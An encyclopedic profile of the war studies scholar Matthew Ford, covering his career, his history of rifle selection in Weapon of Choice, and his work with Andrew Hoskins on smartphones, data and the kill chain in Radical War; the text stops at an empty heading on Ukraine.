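# Matthew Ford, war studies scholar: his career and writings on the technology of war

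## Who is Matthew Ford, and how did he come to war studies?

Matthew Ford is a British scholar of war and an associate professor at the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm, where he moved in 2022 after nine years at the University of Sussex. He studies how armed forces acquire and use technology. His three books cover the infantry rifle (*Weapon of Choice*, 2017), war in an age of digital data (*Radical War*, 2022, with Andrew Hoskins of the University of Glasgow), and the mobile phone (*War in the Smartphone Age*, 2025).

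### War studies, military innovation and the kill chain

War studies is the academic study of war, drawing on history, politics, sociology and strategy. Its scholars may ask why a battle went as it did, as a military historian would, but they are as likely to ask who paid for the weapons, what the public believed about the fighting, or why a government expected force to get it what it wanted. The best-known British department is at King's College London, which gave the name to a department in 1943, closed it in 1948 and opened the present one in 1962 under the historian Michael Howard. Few universities have a department of that name, so people with a doctorate in the field often teach history or international relations, as Ford did for most of his career.

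Ford made his name studying military innovation, which means how armed forces come to adopt new weapons, methods or organisations. Scholars traditionally counted a change as an innovation only if it altered how formations work in the field, was large in scope and impact, and made the force more effective. Ford (2017) set out and disputed these conditions in *Beyond Effectiveness on the Battlefield*.

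The first scholars to write on the subject looked for the causes at the top, among politicians and generals, or in the shock of events. Later ones looked to the bottom, where soldiers adapt under fire. Ford thinks both groups overlook the people in between: the engineers, scientists and officials who turn what soldiers say they need into something a ministry can order and a factory can make. He calls this "middle-out" change. In one of his examples, a Ministry of Supply team went to Tunisia in May 1943 to ask soldiers about their equipment, tabulated 15,000 replies and found that units contradicted one another. When users disagree, someone else has to decide what they want, and Ford is interested in who gets to decide.

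The third term, the kill chain, is military jargon for the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The United States Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, a drone crew might find a truck that may carry a rocket launcher, fix its exact location, and track it as it moves. Targeting means choosing a weapon and getting permission to fire. To engage is to strike the truck, and to assess is to check whether the strike worked. Most of these steps consist of handling information, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the end, since even an accurate missile will kill the wrong person if the identification was wrong.

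A central idea in Ford's later work is that people outside the armed forces now take part in this sequence. King's College London, announcing a panel discussion on his third book, said that smartphones let ordinary people play a direct role in the kill chain.

### From philosophy to the Ministry of Defence

Ford's first degree was in philosophy, at the University of Reading. Before becoming an academic he worked as a management consultant, for the consulting divisions of PwC and IBM according to Navy Leaders' conference biography, *Dr Matthew Ford*. This may have been one continuous job, since IBM bought PwC's consulting business in 2002. He took his MA and doctorate in war studies at King's College London, where he was also a teaching assistant from 2006, and finished the doctorate in 2008. Those dates, and most of the others in his early career, come from his University of Sussex staff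 profile, also titled *Dr Matthew Ford*.

Ford's thesis, *The British Army and the Politics of Rifle Development*, dealt with the army's small arms from 1880 to the 1980s, according to the Royal Armouries' *Matthew Ford*. Over that period the army went from single-shot rifles to the SA80 assault rifle. *Weapon of Choice* later covered the same subject.

After King's, he joined the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, in 2008 as a strategic analyst in its Policy and Capability Studies Department. He therefore worked among government scientists and defence officials, the kind of people central to his account of innovation, before he published much about them. He also taught as a sessional lecturer, hired by the course, in international security at Birkbeck College London in 2008 and 2009, and occasionally in history at Birmingham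 between 2009 and 2011. He held his first regular lectureship, in war and security, at the University of Hull from 2010 to 2013.

### Sussex and Stockholm

Sussex appointed him Lecturer in International Relations in August 2013, and by February 2017 he was a Senior Lecturer. He directed undergraduate studies in international relations from 2014 to 2017 and teaching and learning for the School of Global Studies from 2016 to 2018, and he was the school's deputy head in 2017–18. He later directed postgraduate studies in his subject and advised the university's provost. *Weapon of Choice* came out during these years of administrative work.

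He mostly taught about unconventional wars. The courses that the University of Sussex lists under his name include "Dirty Wars? Conflict and Intervention", a master's course on irregular war, and one that he helped teach on mercenaries, gangs and terrorists. One of his doctoral students, Rupert Culyer, was writing on software-based targeting in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014.

Ford moved from Sussex to the Swedish Defence University between the end of June and the end of September 2022, though these dates are approximate because speakers' biographies are often out of date. On 29 June he and Hoskins spoke about Ukraine to an American defence audience, and NSI's *Ukraine, Connectivity, and the Future of War* (2022), the published summary of the session, lists him as a Senior Lecturer at Sussex. The National Army Museum's *War in the Age of the Smartphone*, which announces a talk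 by the two men at the museum in London, lists him as an associate professor at the Swedish Defence University. The announcement is undated, but Hurst's *War in the Age of the Smartphone*, his publisher's notice of the same event, gives the date as 30 September 2022. Sussex's website still lists him as a Research Associate.

That sequence also means he was almost certainly never a Reader at Sussex, the traditional British grade between senior lecturer and professor. His biographies from February 2017 to June 2022 consistently list him as Senior Lecturer, and any later promotion would have had to come in his last few weeks there.

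His Swedish title is more puzzling to British readers. The Swedish Defence University calls him "Senior Lecturer, Associate Professor" both in its staff listing and in *How smartphones are changing the reality of war* (2025), a news story about his third book. In Britain the two titles mean roughly the same rank, and nobody holds both. Some universities there have replaced "senior lecturer" or "reader" with "associate professor". Swedish universities generally use the titles for different things. "Senior lecturer" translates *universitetslektor*, a normally permanent job that requires a doctorate. "Associate professor" usually translates *docent*, a qualification that a faculty grants to scholars who have published well beyond the doctorate and shown that they can teach and supervise. Becoming a docent doesn't change the holder's job.

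If the Defence University follows that usage, Ford's post is roughly that of a British lecturer or senior lecturer, and his standing as a *docent* is closer to what British universities used to expect of a reader. Neither makes him a full professor, though English-language publicity often blurs the distinction. The Oxford Literary Festival's listing for a March 2026 talk, *War in the Smartphone Age*, uses "Professor Matthew Ford" in one sentence and "associate professor" in the next.

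### Editing, fellowships and awards

Ford was the founding editor of the *British Journal for Military History*, which began publication in 2014. The journal is peer reviewed and free to read online, and its stated aim is to reach people outside universities. This is sensible because military history has many readers without library subscriptions, including serving soldiers, veterans and amateurs. In 2017, he and Hoskins published one of their early joint pieces in the journal, on the future of official military history after the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war.

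He is now an associate editor of the *European Journal of International Security* and edits Technology/Data/War, a book series from Hurst, the London publisher of all three of his own books. Hurst's *Matthew Ford* lists both roles.

Ford won the Society for Military History's Russell F. Weigley Graduate award, which helps graduate students attend the society's annual meeting, and held a fellowship at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The exact dates are unclear, but both came before he finished *Weapon of Choice*, since the Royal Armouries mentioned them while he was still working on the book. In May 2019 he was a visiting scholar at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where American officers take graduate degrees.

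The Royal Historical Society elected Ford a Fellow on 7 February 2025 (Swedish Defence University, *Matthew Ford elected Fellow at the Royal Historical Society*, 2025). He is also an honorary historical consultant to the Royal Armouries in Leeds, an associate of the Imperial War Museum Institute in London and a senior non-resident fellow of the Global and National Security Institute at the University of South Florida.

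### Counterinsurgency and targeting, 2011 to 2014

Ford's thesis was about rifles, but much of what he published around the time of his move to Sussex was about the wars Britain and the United States were then fighting. His University of Sussex publication list, *Matthew Ford*, includes six articles from 2011 to 2014 on counterinsurgency, targeting or military intervention.

The earliest is *Bandwagonistas* (2011), which he wrote with Jeffrey Michaels for the journal *Small Wars and Insurgencies*. Counterinsurgency, or COIN, means defeating armed rebels who live among a civilian population. In the years after 2006, a "population-centric" version, in which armies were to put protecting and winning over civilians ahead of killing rebels, became close to orthodoxy in Washington. Its promoters were nicknamed "COINdinistas", and the article's title is a pun on that name. Michaels and Ford argued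 that these promoters had come to dominate the discussion by using selected readings of history to support their case. The subtitle includes the term "rhetorical re-description", which means describing a thing in new words so that an audience judges it differently. For instance, an unpopular war becomes easier to defend when it is described as protecting villagers.

This is a plausible account of how a doctrine wins, but the COIN camp could have won the argument by rhetoric and still been right about Afghanistan. Writers of military doctrine nearly always pick the history that suits them, and a doctrine based on selective history may still work. The article already deals with a question that runs through Ford's work on weapons, which is who gets to define the problem that a military solution is supposed to solve.

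The articles on targeting bear more directly on his later books. Insurgents wear no uniform, so analysts must infer who they are in the first step of the kill chain. An analyst may have an informant's word, a chart of who phones whom, or some knowledge of local families and their feuds, and these can point to different men. *Finding the target, fixing the method* (2012) examines the "methodological tensions" in identifying insurgents, and the verbs in its title come from the chain's first two steps. How anyone knows that a person is an enemy is a familiar kind of question for a philosophy graduate like Ford. His Sussex profile lists "the epistemology of battle", the study of what people can know about fighting and how they know it, among his research interests.

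A 2013 article for a Spanish intelligence journal was about "precision targeting and the industrialisation of the Intelligence Cycle" in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the intelligence cycle, commanders ask a question, collectors gather material, analysts interpret it and somebody passes the answer back. American special forces in Iraq did this so fast that phones and papers from one raid could supply the targets for the next, so "industrialisation" is a good word for it. Each morning they could easily report the number of raids to their superiors, but it is much harder to count the men whom analysts identified wrongly, and harder still to say whether the raids brought the end of the war nearer.

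Ford's other articles from these years were about what should come next. *COIN is dead – long live transformation* (2012), written with Patrick Rose and Howard Body, appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. "Transformation" was the Pentagon's word for rebuilding forces around sensors, networks and precision weapons. In 2014 he published a short essay on how Britain should think about intervention after ten years of counterinsurgency, and a longer study of how Britain used soldiers to train, advise and reassure in Uganda, Rhodesia–Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone, a practice known as defence diplomacy.

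By 2017 Ford had concluded from Iraq and Afghanistan that the British Army was adapting faster and faster on the battlefield while its adaptations mattered less and less to the outcome. The army, he wrote, had become excellent at learning lessons quickly. It kept adding new sights, grips, range finders and grenade launchers to its rifles as insurgents changed their tactics. Meanwhile commanders had started to judge the campaigns by signs of a developing civil society, even as special forces went on trying to win individual fights in kill-or-capture raids. His conclusion bears on the three conditions for a military innovation, because anyone who defines innovation by success in battle would miss what had gone wrong.

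Ford does little to demonstrate this. He doesn't measure how fast the army adapted or what the adaptations achieved, and rifle accessories are weak evidence for a claim about the result of two wars. A defender of the older definition could reply that the army did innovate, but that the politicians had given it a task no innovation could accomplish. To answer, Ford would need cases with a record long enough to show who wanted which weapon and why, and the case he knew best was the rifle.

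## What does "Weapon of Choice" say about how armies choose their rifles?

In *Weapon of Choice*, Ford (2017) traces how Western armies, mainly the British and American, chose their rifles in the twentieth century. He argues that several groups disputed each choice, and that power within the army, the ministry and the alliance mattered at least as much as battlefield evidence.

Most writers on military technology prefer aircraft, missiles or computers. Ford picked the rifle because it is simple. It has perhaps 120 parts and changes slowly, so if armies choose any weapon on technical merit alone, it should be the rifle. He finds that they don't choose rifles this way, and he expects the same of weapons that outsiders find harder to understand.

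The book's theory is the social shaping of technology, the view that a technology's form results from choices and struggles among groups of people, not from technical merit alone. Prabhu (2017), in *Ford’s ‘Weapon Of Choice’ Reveals How Social Factors Influence Military Innovation*, traces Ford's version to two earlier works. Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar, in *The Machine at Work*, deny that a machine's worth comes from a property built into it. Donald MacKenzie, in *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of nuclear missile guidance, treats accuracy as something people had to work to achieve and could one day "uninvent".

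A more powerful cartridge has a longer range, but it also kicks harder and weighs more, so the soldier has less control in rapid fire and carries fewer rounds. Physics determines this trade-off, but an army can't use it to predict how far away the enemy will be or whether frightened conscripts will take aim. Officers who disagree about those things will want different rifles.

Armies sometimes choose a rifle because it lets them avoid settling a disagreement over tactics. Ford (2013) concluded in *Towards a revolution in firepower?* that the British Army adopted the Lee-Metford magazine rifle in 1888 mainly because it didn't force any group in the army to accept another group's tactics. In *Marksmanship, officer-man relations and the Short Magazine Lee-Enfield*, Ford (2016) gave the cavalry and the Indian Army an important part in the choice of its successor, the Short Magazine Lee-Enfield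 of 1903. Historians usually explain that choice by the army's bad shooting in the Boer War.

### Who gets a say

The book gives each group a chapter, starting with the infantry, whose authority comes from having been under fire. But soldiers want different things, as the Ministry of Supply's survey in Tunisia had shown, so an engineer can write a specification that no soldier asked for and present it as what soldiers need. Giacomo Macola (2018), reviewing the book in *Technology and Culture*, thought Ford especially good on how engineers changed users' minds without appearing to know better than the users.

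Scientists come in as referees when the engineers are deadlocked. They lose that position as soon as they disagree with each other, and officials and generals can then settle the matter by rank. On his blog Gun Culture 2.0, the sociologist David Yamane highlights an American example from the book. In 1929 an army panel known as the Pig Board found that a smaller .276-inch cartridge was as lethal as the standard .30-06 at 600 yards and only slightly less lethal at 1,000. Another board recommended the smaller cartridge after further tests, but General Douglas MacArthur rejected it and the army kept the .30-06.

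The last two groups are allies, who can insist on their own ammunition as a condition of cooperation, and manufacturers, who want orders. All six groups influenced what happened to the British rifle after the Second World War.

### Britain's search for a new rifle, 1944 to 1953

In 1944 most British infantrymen carried a .303-inch Lee-Enfield, a bolt-action rifle, and had to work the bolt by hand after every shot. Major-General Wilson, the Director of Infantry at the War Office, wanted a weapon that could fire single aimed shots at a distance and switch to automatic fire at close range. Operational researchers, the scientists who went out with the armies to analyse the fighting, supported him. In July 1945 weapons staff with the British forces in north-west Europe similarly judged that lighter weapons were worth more than the ability to hit someone far away on the few occasions when the chance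 arose.

Post-war research on visibility supported the same conclusion. Of the distances at which a soldier lying down could see a man standing up, 70 per cent were under 274 metres and 90 per cent were under 822. Ford gives these figures in the book and repeats them in *The false promise of new technology* (Wavell Room, 2025). They measure only what a soldier can see, and far fewer soldiers can hit a man at 500 metres than can see one, so the 30 per cent of sightings beyond 274 metres are weaker evidence for the value of marksmanship than they might seem.

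In 1947 a panel of British experts chose a .280-inch (7 mm) bullet, in a cartridge with about half the recoil of the .303. Engineers at the Armament Design Establishment built a rifle for it, the EM-2. It was a "bullpup", with the magazine behind the trigger, which made it short. The firearms historian Matthew Moss (2016) reports in *How Churchill Paved the Way for NATO's Standard Ammunition* that the EM-2 fired 84 aimed shots a minute at a demonstration in 1951, against 43 for the American M1 Garand and 27 for the Lee-Enfield.

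Meanwhile the army's most senior officers were going back to marksmanship. They met at the Hotel Metropole in London in July 1949 because Field Marshal Slim, the head of the army, had watched its annual shooting competition at Bisley and found the standard "deplorable". The Royal Air Force had even won several of the main prizes. General Gale, who ran military training, told the meeting that automatic weapons were poor at killing and wasted ammunition, and that soldiers should learn to kill "one shot, one man". Ford tells this story in the Second World War Research Group's *One shot, one man* and concludes that six years of fighting had left British commanders without an agreed view of how infantry win. Montgomery had kept this disagreement from surfacing during the war by relying on artillery and air power.

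The American cartridge, the .30-inch T65, had 40 per cent more muzzle energy than the British .280, and too much recoil for anyone to control on automatic. American officers would not accept a round with less wounding power than the one they already had. In trials in 1950, the British bullet held its speed better, while the American one had a longer range and was more accurate at a distance, so each side could cite results that favoured its own round.

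Clement Attlee's Labour government announced in April 1951 that Britain would adopt the EM-2 anyway. Churchill, who had attacked the decision in opposition, returned to office that October. In November he tried both rifles in the rain at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. He fired 20 rounds from the EM-2 at 100 yards and hit the target nine times. After 11 rounds from the American T25 he "did not wish to fire the damn thing any more". Even so, he refused to go ahead with the .280 unless the Americans agreed, and a meeting with President Truman in January 1952 did not change their position. In December 1953 the British Army adopted the FAL, a Belgian rifle made by Fabrique Nationale (FN), in the American calibre, by then called 7.62 × 51 mm. FN had earlier supported the British cartridge. Army Technology also dates NATO's choice of the calibre to 1953, though Ford has elsewhere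 given 1957.

Ford remarks that the weapon "bore no relation to the battlefield conditions that inspired its selection". He attributes the choice partly to Churchill's view of tactics, quoting him as saying that a high rate of fire was seldom an advantage because soldiers could already shoot off more than they could carry. Moss's account, which rests on a brigadier's report of the day at Chequers, differs slightly. In it, Churchill said that he wasn't disputing the technical conclusions, but wanted an "Atlantic pool of weapons" from which the allies could draw in wartime. In both accounts, the evidence about how soldiers shoot didn't decide the matter. But if Moss is right, Churchill had a sound military reason for overruling it, because an army that runs out of ammunition can't use the supplies of an ally whose rifles have a different calibre.

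In 1957 the US Army chose its own M14 over the FAL, which it had agreed to adopt. In 1964 it adopted the M16, which fires a 5.56 mm round, smaller than the British round it had refused.

### NATO tries again

By the 1970s the allies wanted a lighter standard cartridge. In *Military identities, conventional capability and the politics of NATO standardisation*, Ford and Gould (2019) follow the argument using actor-network theory, a sociological method for tracing how one party defines a problem so that others must come to it for the solution. The Americans had the M16, and changing calibre would cost them an estimated $360 million. The West Germans expected to fight from inside armoured vehicles in wooded country, and their study had found that soldiers hit a man-sized target with one shot in ten at normal battle ranges. They were developing a 4.7 mm round with no brass case, for a rifle that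 fired very fast bursts. Before the trials, a minister told the Commons that the British entry was a 4.85 mm rifle and a light support weapon (Hansard, *Army small arms weapon system*).

None of the three got its way entirely. NATO took 5.56 mm as its second calibre and based the standard on FN's SS109 bullet, according to Hansard (1981). The Belgians had offered an improved round in the calibre the Americans already used, so it was easier for Washington to accept than a British or German one. West Germany held out for its caseless rifle.

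Britain then had to redesign its rifle for the new round, which led to the SA80. Ford's history of the weapon shows how many purposes one rifle can serve. The army wanted a rifle short enough to use from armoured vehicles, and a bullet that did less damage than the 7.62 mm, whose wounds were a public relations disaster in Northern Ireland. The directors of the Royal Small Arms Factory at Enfield wanted work because they were running out of orders and expected privatisation. The government sold the factory's parent company while the design still had problems. The SA80 failed in the 1991 Gulf War partly because Britain had hurriedly bought ammunition from Switzerland and Belgium that used a different propellant from the British rounds the rifle was designed for.

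### "Gucci kit" and the anxious infantryman

Ford's chapter on industry is about the FN Minimi, a light machine gun that the British Army adopted in 1999. He argues that manufacturers had learned to sell to soldiers the way companies sell to shoppers. "Gucci kit" is army slang for equipment that soldiers weren't issued and are usually proud of. Ford says that professionals want tools that work but also want to do the job with some style, and that a company that supplies special forces or the Parachute Regiment can count on other soldiers wanting the same equipment.

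Ford argues that industry exploits what he calls "infantry status anxiety". Infantrymen have reason to be anxious, because they are central to the army's idea of itself but do comparatively little of the killing. In American figures for the Second World War, small arms account for between 14 and 31 per cent of casualties, depending on the theatre. Industry can therefore sell a better rifle as a way to make the infantryman matter. Ford worries that armies which buy on this basis will keep adding expensive parts to old designs. Macola also took from the chapter a worry about democratic control of what the forces buy.

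It is hard to tell from this how often armies choose rifles out of vanity rather than judgement. The book's jacket shows a US Navy SEAL with FN's SCAR rifle, which American special forces chose in 2009. A commenter on Yamane's blog pointed out that after trials they dropped the 5.56 mm version because it was not enough of an improvement on what they already had, as a careful buyer would. Ford himself gives a practical reason for the return of 7.62 mm rifles in Afghanistan, where overloaded British soldiers needed to hit people more than 300 metres away without firing a £90,000 missile.

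### How does anyone know that a bullet works?

When the Americans insisted on wounding power in the 1950s, they assumed that someone could measure it. In a 2009 article on British infantry weapons and operational research from 1943 to 1953, Ford had argued against the belief that battle drives technical change because armies must adopt whatever works or lose. Researchers collected evidence from the front, but it was only one of several arguments that reached the War Office, and Wilson and Gale drew opposite lessons from the same war.

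In *The epistemology of lethality*, Ford (2019) asks whether the scientists had a reliable measure of lethality. Nineteenth-century testers tested how deep a bullet went into wood and, by the 1880s, whether it would kill a cavalry horse. Two American officers then popularised "stopping power". Between the world wars, American ordnance officials replaced this with a single figure for the kinetic energy needed to kill, 58 foot-pounds (about 80 joules).

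The British anatomist Solly Zuckerman tested that figure against the injured and the dead. Kinetic energy is half the mass multiplied by the square of the velocity, so a bomb fragment travelling at 2,000 feet per second must weigh about 400 milligrams to carry 58 foot-pounds. In 1942 Zuckerman's team found that fragments of 52 milligrams, which carry about an eighth of that energy at the same speed, could put people in hospital. They proposed that damage depended on the momentum (mass times velocity) that a projectile lost in the body, and that this momentum determined only how likely the person was to be disabled. This helped to explain why wounded men often kept fighting, as Canadians had on the beach at Dieppe.

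The US Army's doctors disliked this and turned to a Princeton zoologist, Edmund Newton Harvey. He photographed the cavity that a fast bullet briefly opens and found that its volume was proportional to the energy delivered. Later American researchers judged 58 foot-pounds a fair approximation. Nobody had settled the dispute by the mid-1950s, but the American measure prevailed because the Americans kept funding research after the British stopped.

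This history only partly explains the fate of the .280, because both rival cartridges left the muzzle with well over a thousand foot-pounds and would pass a 58 foot-pound test at any range where a rifleman had a chance of hitting. The obstacle was the American demand that the .280 match the existing round. The firearms website Forgotten Weapons lists among the book's main questions whether the British could have won by challenging that standard instead of trying to meet it.

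Ford also makes the political claim that armed forces treat the 58 foot-pound figure as taboo because close questioning would undermine their case for using force. He contrasts it with British prosecutors' guidance, under which air weapons above 6 foot-pounds count as "specially dangerous", and asks which standard should apply when soldiers do police work abroad. That is a good question, but the two figures serve different purposes. Prosecutors need to know what might kill someone, while an army needs to know what will reliably stop him, so some gap between the figures doesn't indicate a double standard. Ford infers the taboo from who benefits from the figure, which is weaker evidence than an official refusing to examine it.

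### What reviewers objected to

Macola, a historian of Africa at the University of Kent, thought the book succeeded "admirably" as a sociology of military innovation, but he had two reservations. Ford writes that buying weapons "is as much about fashion as it is about effectiveness", and Macola found that he never developed this idea systematically or said enough about what soldiers' weapons mean to them. Macola also wondered whether the success of the Soviet AK-47 had influenced British and American planners more than Ford allows. The second reservation is more damaging, because a rival's good rifle could make an army change its mind whatever its internal politics. Ford and Gould do mention the Soviet threat as a reason for the Germans to want a lighter rifle, but their manuscript dates from the month before Macola's review, so it is not a reply to him.

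Prabhu, who discloses that he and Ford were fellows at West Point together, asked whether Ford makes too much of the social side. He argued that engineers know the best design on paper may be unaffordable, and that part of their work remains purely technical. Ford comes closest to answering this in the lethality article, where he finds disagreement over what looks like the most technical question of all. He doesn't deny there that bullets shatter bone or follow predictable paths.

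A related difficulty is that Ford needs a standard of effectiveness himself. He can call the 1953 rifle unsuited to the battlefield only if there are facts about what the battlefield required, and he relies on such facts when he gives advice. In his 2025 article he argued against a new British calibre meant to defeat body armour at 600 metres, on grounds of weight, cost and supply, and warned that changing the rifle, the ammunition and the factory all at once was "a recipe for weapon failure".

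A reader noticed a smaller error in the book, which gives a muzzle velocity in joules, a unit of energy. Ford readily conceded the point in the comments under Gun Culture 2.0's *What a study military small arms innovation has to teach us about* (2018), calling it an honest error and promising to correct it if there was ever a second edition.

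## What did Ford and Andrew Hoskins argue in "Radical War"?

In *Radical War*, published in March 2022, Ford and Hoskins argue that the smartphone has merged the means of fighting a war with the means of watching it. People who film, post and message produce data that armies can use to find targets, and the same data shape what other people believe about the fighting.

"Radical War" was a change of subject for Ford, who had earlier studied how officers, engineers and allies argued for years over which rifle soldiers should carry. By contrast, soldiers and civilians bought smartphones themselves, without any ministry ordering them. To explain the effects, Ford needed a co-author who understood media.

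### Hoskins, Chilcot and the official record

Hoskins studies how societies remember wars, and how that memory changes when letters, photographs and reports become digital files. He was the founding editor of the journals *Memory Studies* and *Digital War*. He was at Glasgow when the book came out, and now holds a chair in AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, according to *Team*, the staff page of his current research project, WARSHARE. Ford brought to the book his knowledge of how armed forces work as organisations. In a podcast interview, Sherman, Ford and Patja's *‘War in the Smartphone Age,’ with Matthew Ford* (2025), he described the book as an effort to bring media studies and war studies closer together.

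Ford and Hoskins wrote about government records before they wrote about phones. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war reported on 6 July 2016. Within two weeks Ford (2016), in *Chilcot and the politics of Britain’s military history*, complained that military historians worked too slowly to affect public debate and took too little interest in which documents officials kept. The next year Hoskins and Ford (2017), in *Flawed, yet Authoritative?*, asked whether the government could still produce an official history of the war, written by an author it commissions and gives early access to secret files.

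Hoskins and Ford's best example of what an army loses without a reliable record is Baha Mousa, an Iraqi who died in British custody in Basra in 2003 after soldiers tortured him. Britain had banned hooding, sleep deprivation and three other techniques in 1972, but by 2003 the army had no written policy or doctrine against them. Hoskins and Ford blame the Ministry of Defence for spending too little on keeping such knowledge. Better record-keeping would not have saved Mousa if the army forgot the ban on purpose, as the historian Huw Bennett thinks. They cite Bennett in a footnote.

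An official historian of Iraq would also be short of time. Every earlier official military history had come out before the public could see the files, and British departments now pass their records to the National Archives after 20 years, so the Iraq papers were due to start moving there in 2023. But officers who are still serving can put pressure on an author. In 1931 a general who had served at Gallipoli read a draft of the official history and advised cutting a remark about "a total absence of higher leadership", which was then removed. Hoskins and Ford estimated that the main Iraq commanders would not have retired before 2020, which left three years to write up a six-year campaign. They added that the earliest official volumes on the Second World War have generally aged worst, which is in tension with Ford's call the year before for faster work.

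The newer difficulty was that the Iraq war left a mass of emails and slides with little structure, whereas earlier historians could browse paper folders that a clerk had put in order. Hoskins and Ford thought that an author would need data-mining software, and perhaps a team. No one can read an archive this big, but a person with the right software can search it for almost anything, including individual people.

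By May 2021 Ford was calling the wider setting the "new war ecology". NSI's *On the New War Ecology* (2021), a summary of a talk he gave to an American defence audience, lists three things that had changed war: the collection and storage of data, the control of information, and the attention of audiences. He also warned of "memory decay", because digital storage makes the past easy to find but also easy to quote out of context and throw away.

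### From phone to archive to target

The three parts of *Radical War* cover data, attention and control. Ford and Hoskins use "data" to mean any information in digital form. "Datafication" means turning everyday activity into such data, and they apply the term to battle as well. Attention covers what people notice about a war and what they make of it. Control is power over how the data reach people's attention. All this happens in what they call the "war ecology", an environment of devices, platforms, archives and users. They chose the word "ecology" because these parts depend on one another.

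When someone films a street or sends a message, the phone can record the time and place. A platform stores the film and other people copy it. Over time, the copies build up into what Ford and Hoskins call "accidental archives". People use them to remember what happened, and police, soldiers and militias can search them for individuals.

One of their examples is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Supporters of President Trump recorded and broadcast themselves breaking in, and the FBI used the recordings to identify and arrest them. The recordings also gave other Trump supporters an archive to look back on and use in campaigning for his return. The risks were greater in Kabul, where Afghans had grown used to posting and storing whatever they liked. When the Taliban retook the city in August 2021, Afghans had to decide what to delete. They couldn't throw their phones away, because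 they needed them to find out what was happening at the airport.

These cases are good evidence that a record can outlast its original purpose, but weaker evidence about battle, since the Capitol attack was a riot and the Kabul example describes what people feared. Two other examples are closer to the kill chain. Armed forces used WhatsApp to coordinate Reaper drone attacks in Mosul, and the Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can collect a phone's location and listen through its microphone.

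Ford and Hoskins's largest claim about targeting is about software that links separate datasets and looks for patterns. Scott Timcke, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics in July 2022, quotes their conclusion that "the result is an infinite capacity to produce targets". This was a forecast in 2022, and it is plausible if it refers to lists of targets, because software with enough phone records will always find one more person who called a suspicious number. Ford explains in his articles on Iraq and Afghanistan why many of the people on such a list would be the wrong targets.

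### Attention and control

From the newspaper reports of the Crimean War in the 1850s to the television age, Western publics followed wars as distant events. Ford and Hoskins think this has ended, because each person now sees a different selection of images, out of order and often without a source.

Ford and Hoskins open with the Christchurch massacre of March 2019, in which a gunman livestreamed his attack on two New Zealand mosques and killed 51 people. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Ford and Hoskins stress that nobody can know how many copies survived, or how many people watched on encrypted services. They are right, but Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million of the 1.5 million at upload. If governments and newspapers have lost control, some of it has gone to companies. Timcke draws the same lesson from the book, and adds that states are struggling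 to control the companies.

Some states have kept a good deal of control over how their wars are portrayed. Before Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia in September 2020, its army released a rock song whose video featured the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into. The video went viral during the fighting, while people on social media debated whether drones had made tanks obsolete. Azerbaijan's government cracked down on critics at home, ran its own propaganda and launched cyber-attacks on Armenia, where the internet was freer. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in August 2022, noted that digital archives can help authoritarian governments control what their citizens see. The idea that the state is losing control of the story therefore fits democracies better than dictatorships.

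The evidence on attention is also incomplete. Counts of uploads and views measure how far a video spread, but they don't measure what viewers came to believe. Huminski objects that people who see the same footage of a war may react differently, or not at all. Ford and Hoskins's claim that a viral video shaped perceptions of the Azerbaijani campaign is an interpretation, and a survey of viewers might have shown something else.

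### Why the smartphone and not artificial intelligence?

According to Timcke, Ford and Hoskins deliberately avoided both Silicon Valley's hype about AI and machine learning and the alarm about cyberwar that think tanks profit from. They base their argument on "the habituated use of the smartphone". The book came out eight months before ChatGPT, so they were judging an earlier generation of AI. In their account, algorithms determine which posts people see on social media and in what order, and they connect one set of records to another in targeting. Both uses depend on billions of people carrying phones and using them without much thought.

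Even opinions about advanced weapons reach most people through a phone. Ford and Hoskins point out that whatever footage happened to be online did much to shape the argument about drones and tanks in 2020. Ford had already shown how manufacturers sell rifles on image as well as performance, and the Harpy's appearance in a music video is an extreme case of the same thing.

They go further and write that the smartphone is "replacing the rifle as the weapon of choice" for people who take part in war en masse. Timcke sees "considerable merit" in the argument about phones and kill chains but thinks they overplay it here. A phone can help to find, fix and track a target, but something else has to hit it, so it is better compared to an artillery observer's binoculars and radio. The phone could still be at least as important as the rifle. Ford noted in his first book that infantrymen do comparatively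 little of the killing, and a phone used to direct artillery could easily do more damage than a rifle.

### Has the bystander disappeared?

Hurst's description of Ford and Hoskins's book claims that connected devices "remove the bystander from war" and leave everyone either a victim or a perpetrator. In the book itself, Ford and Hoskins write of a "war without bystanders" and "participant combatants".

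A Ukrainian who messages the position of a Russian tank to the army has taken part in the war by any ordinary standard. An Afghan with old photographs on her phone hasn't, though she may be harmed because of them. Someone in Leeds who watches a clip of an explosion and scrolls on has neither helped nor been harmed. To include that person, Ford and Hoskins have to count watching as taking part, on the grounds that the combatants are competing for attention. That makes the claim true but much less interesting, because governments also competed for the attention of newspaper readers in 1916. If taking part means contributing to violence or being harmed by it, most phone owners are still bystanders to most wars. Ford said in the 2021 talk that some regions had limited internet access.

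Civilians also supplied military intelligence in earlier wars. In 1942 the BBC asked the British public for holiday photographs and postcards of the European coast, and the planners of the Normandy landings used them. A civilian's picture of a tank can now reach the military while the tank is still there, and the person who took it may not know that anyone is using it.

Huminski objects that a soldier is much more of a participant than someone watching TikTok, who can switch it off. Timcke's objection is more serious. He suspects that talk of a war without bystanders helps to break down the boundary between observing a war and fighting it, and he thinks reluctant participants deserve finer distinctions. His concern gets some support from Ford and Hoskins's talk of 29 June 2022, which NSI summarised. They said that Russian soldiers had in some cases fired on Ukrainians who were filming them.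 Ford and Hoskins mean to describe this danger, but an army could use their phrase to excuse such shootings. Whether civilians lose any legal protection by filming is a separate question.

### Ukraine as a test

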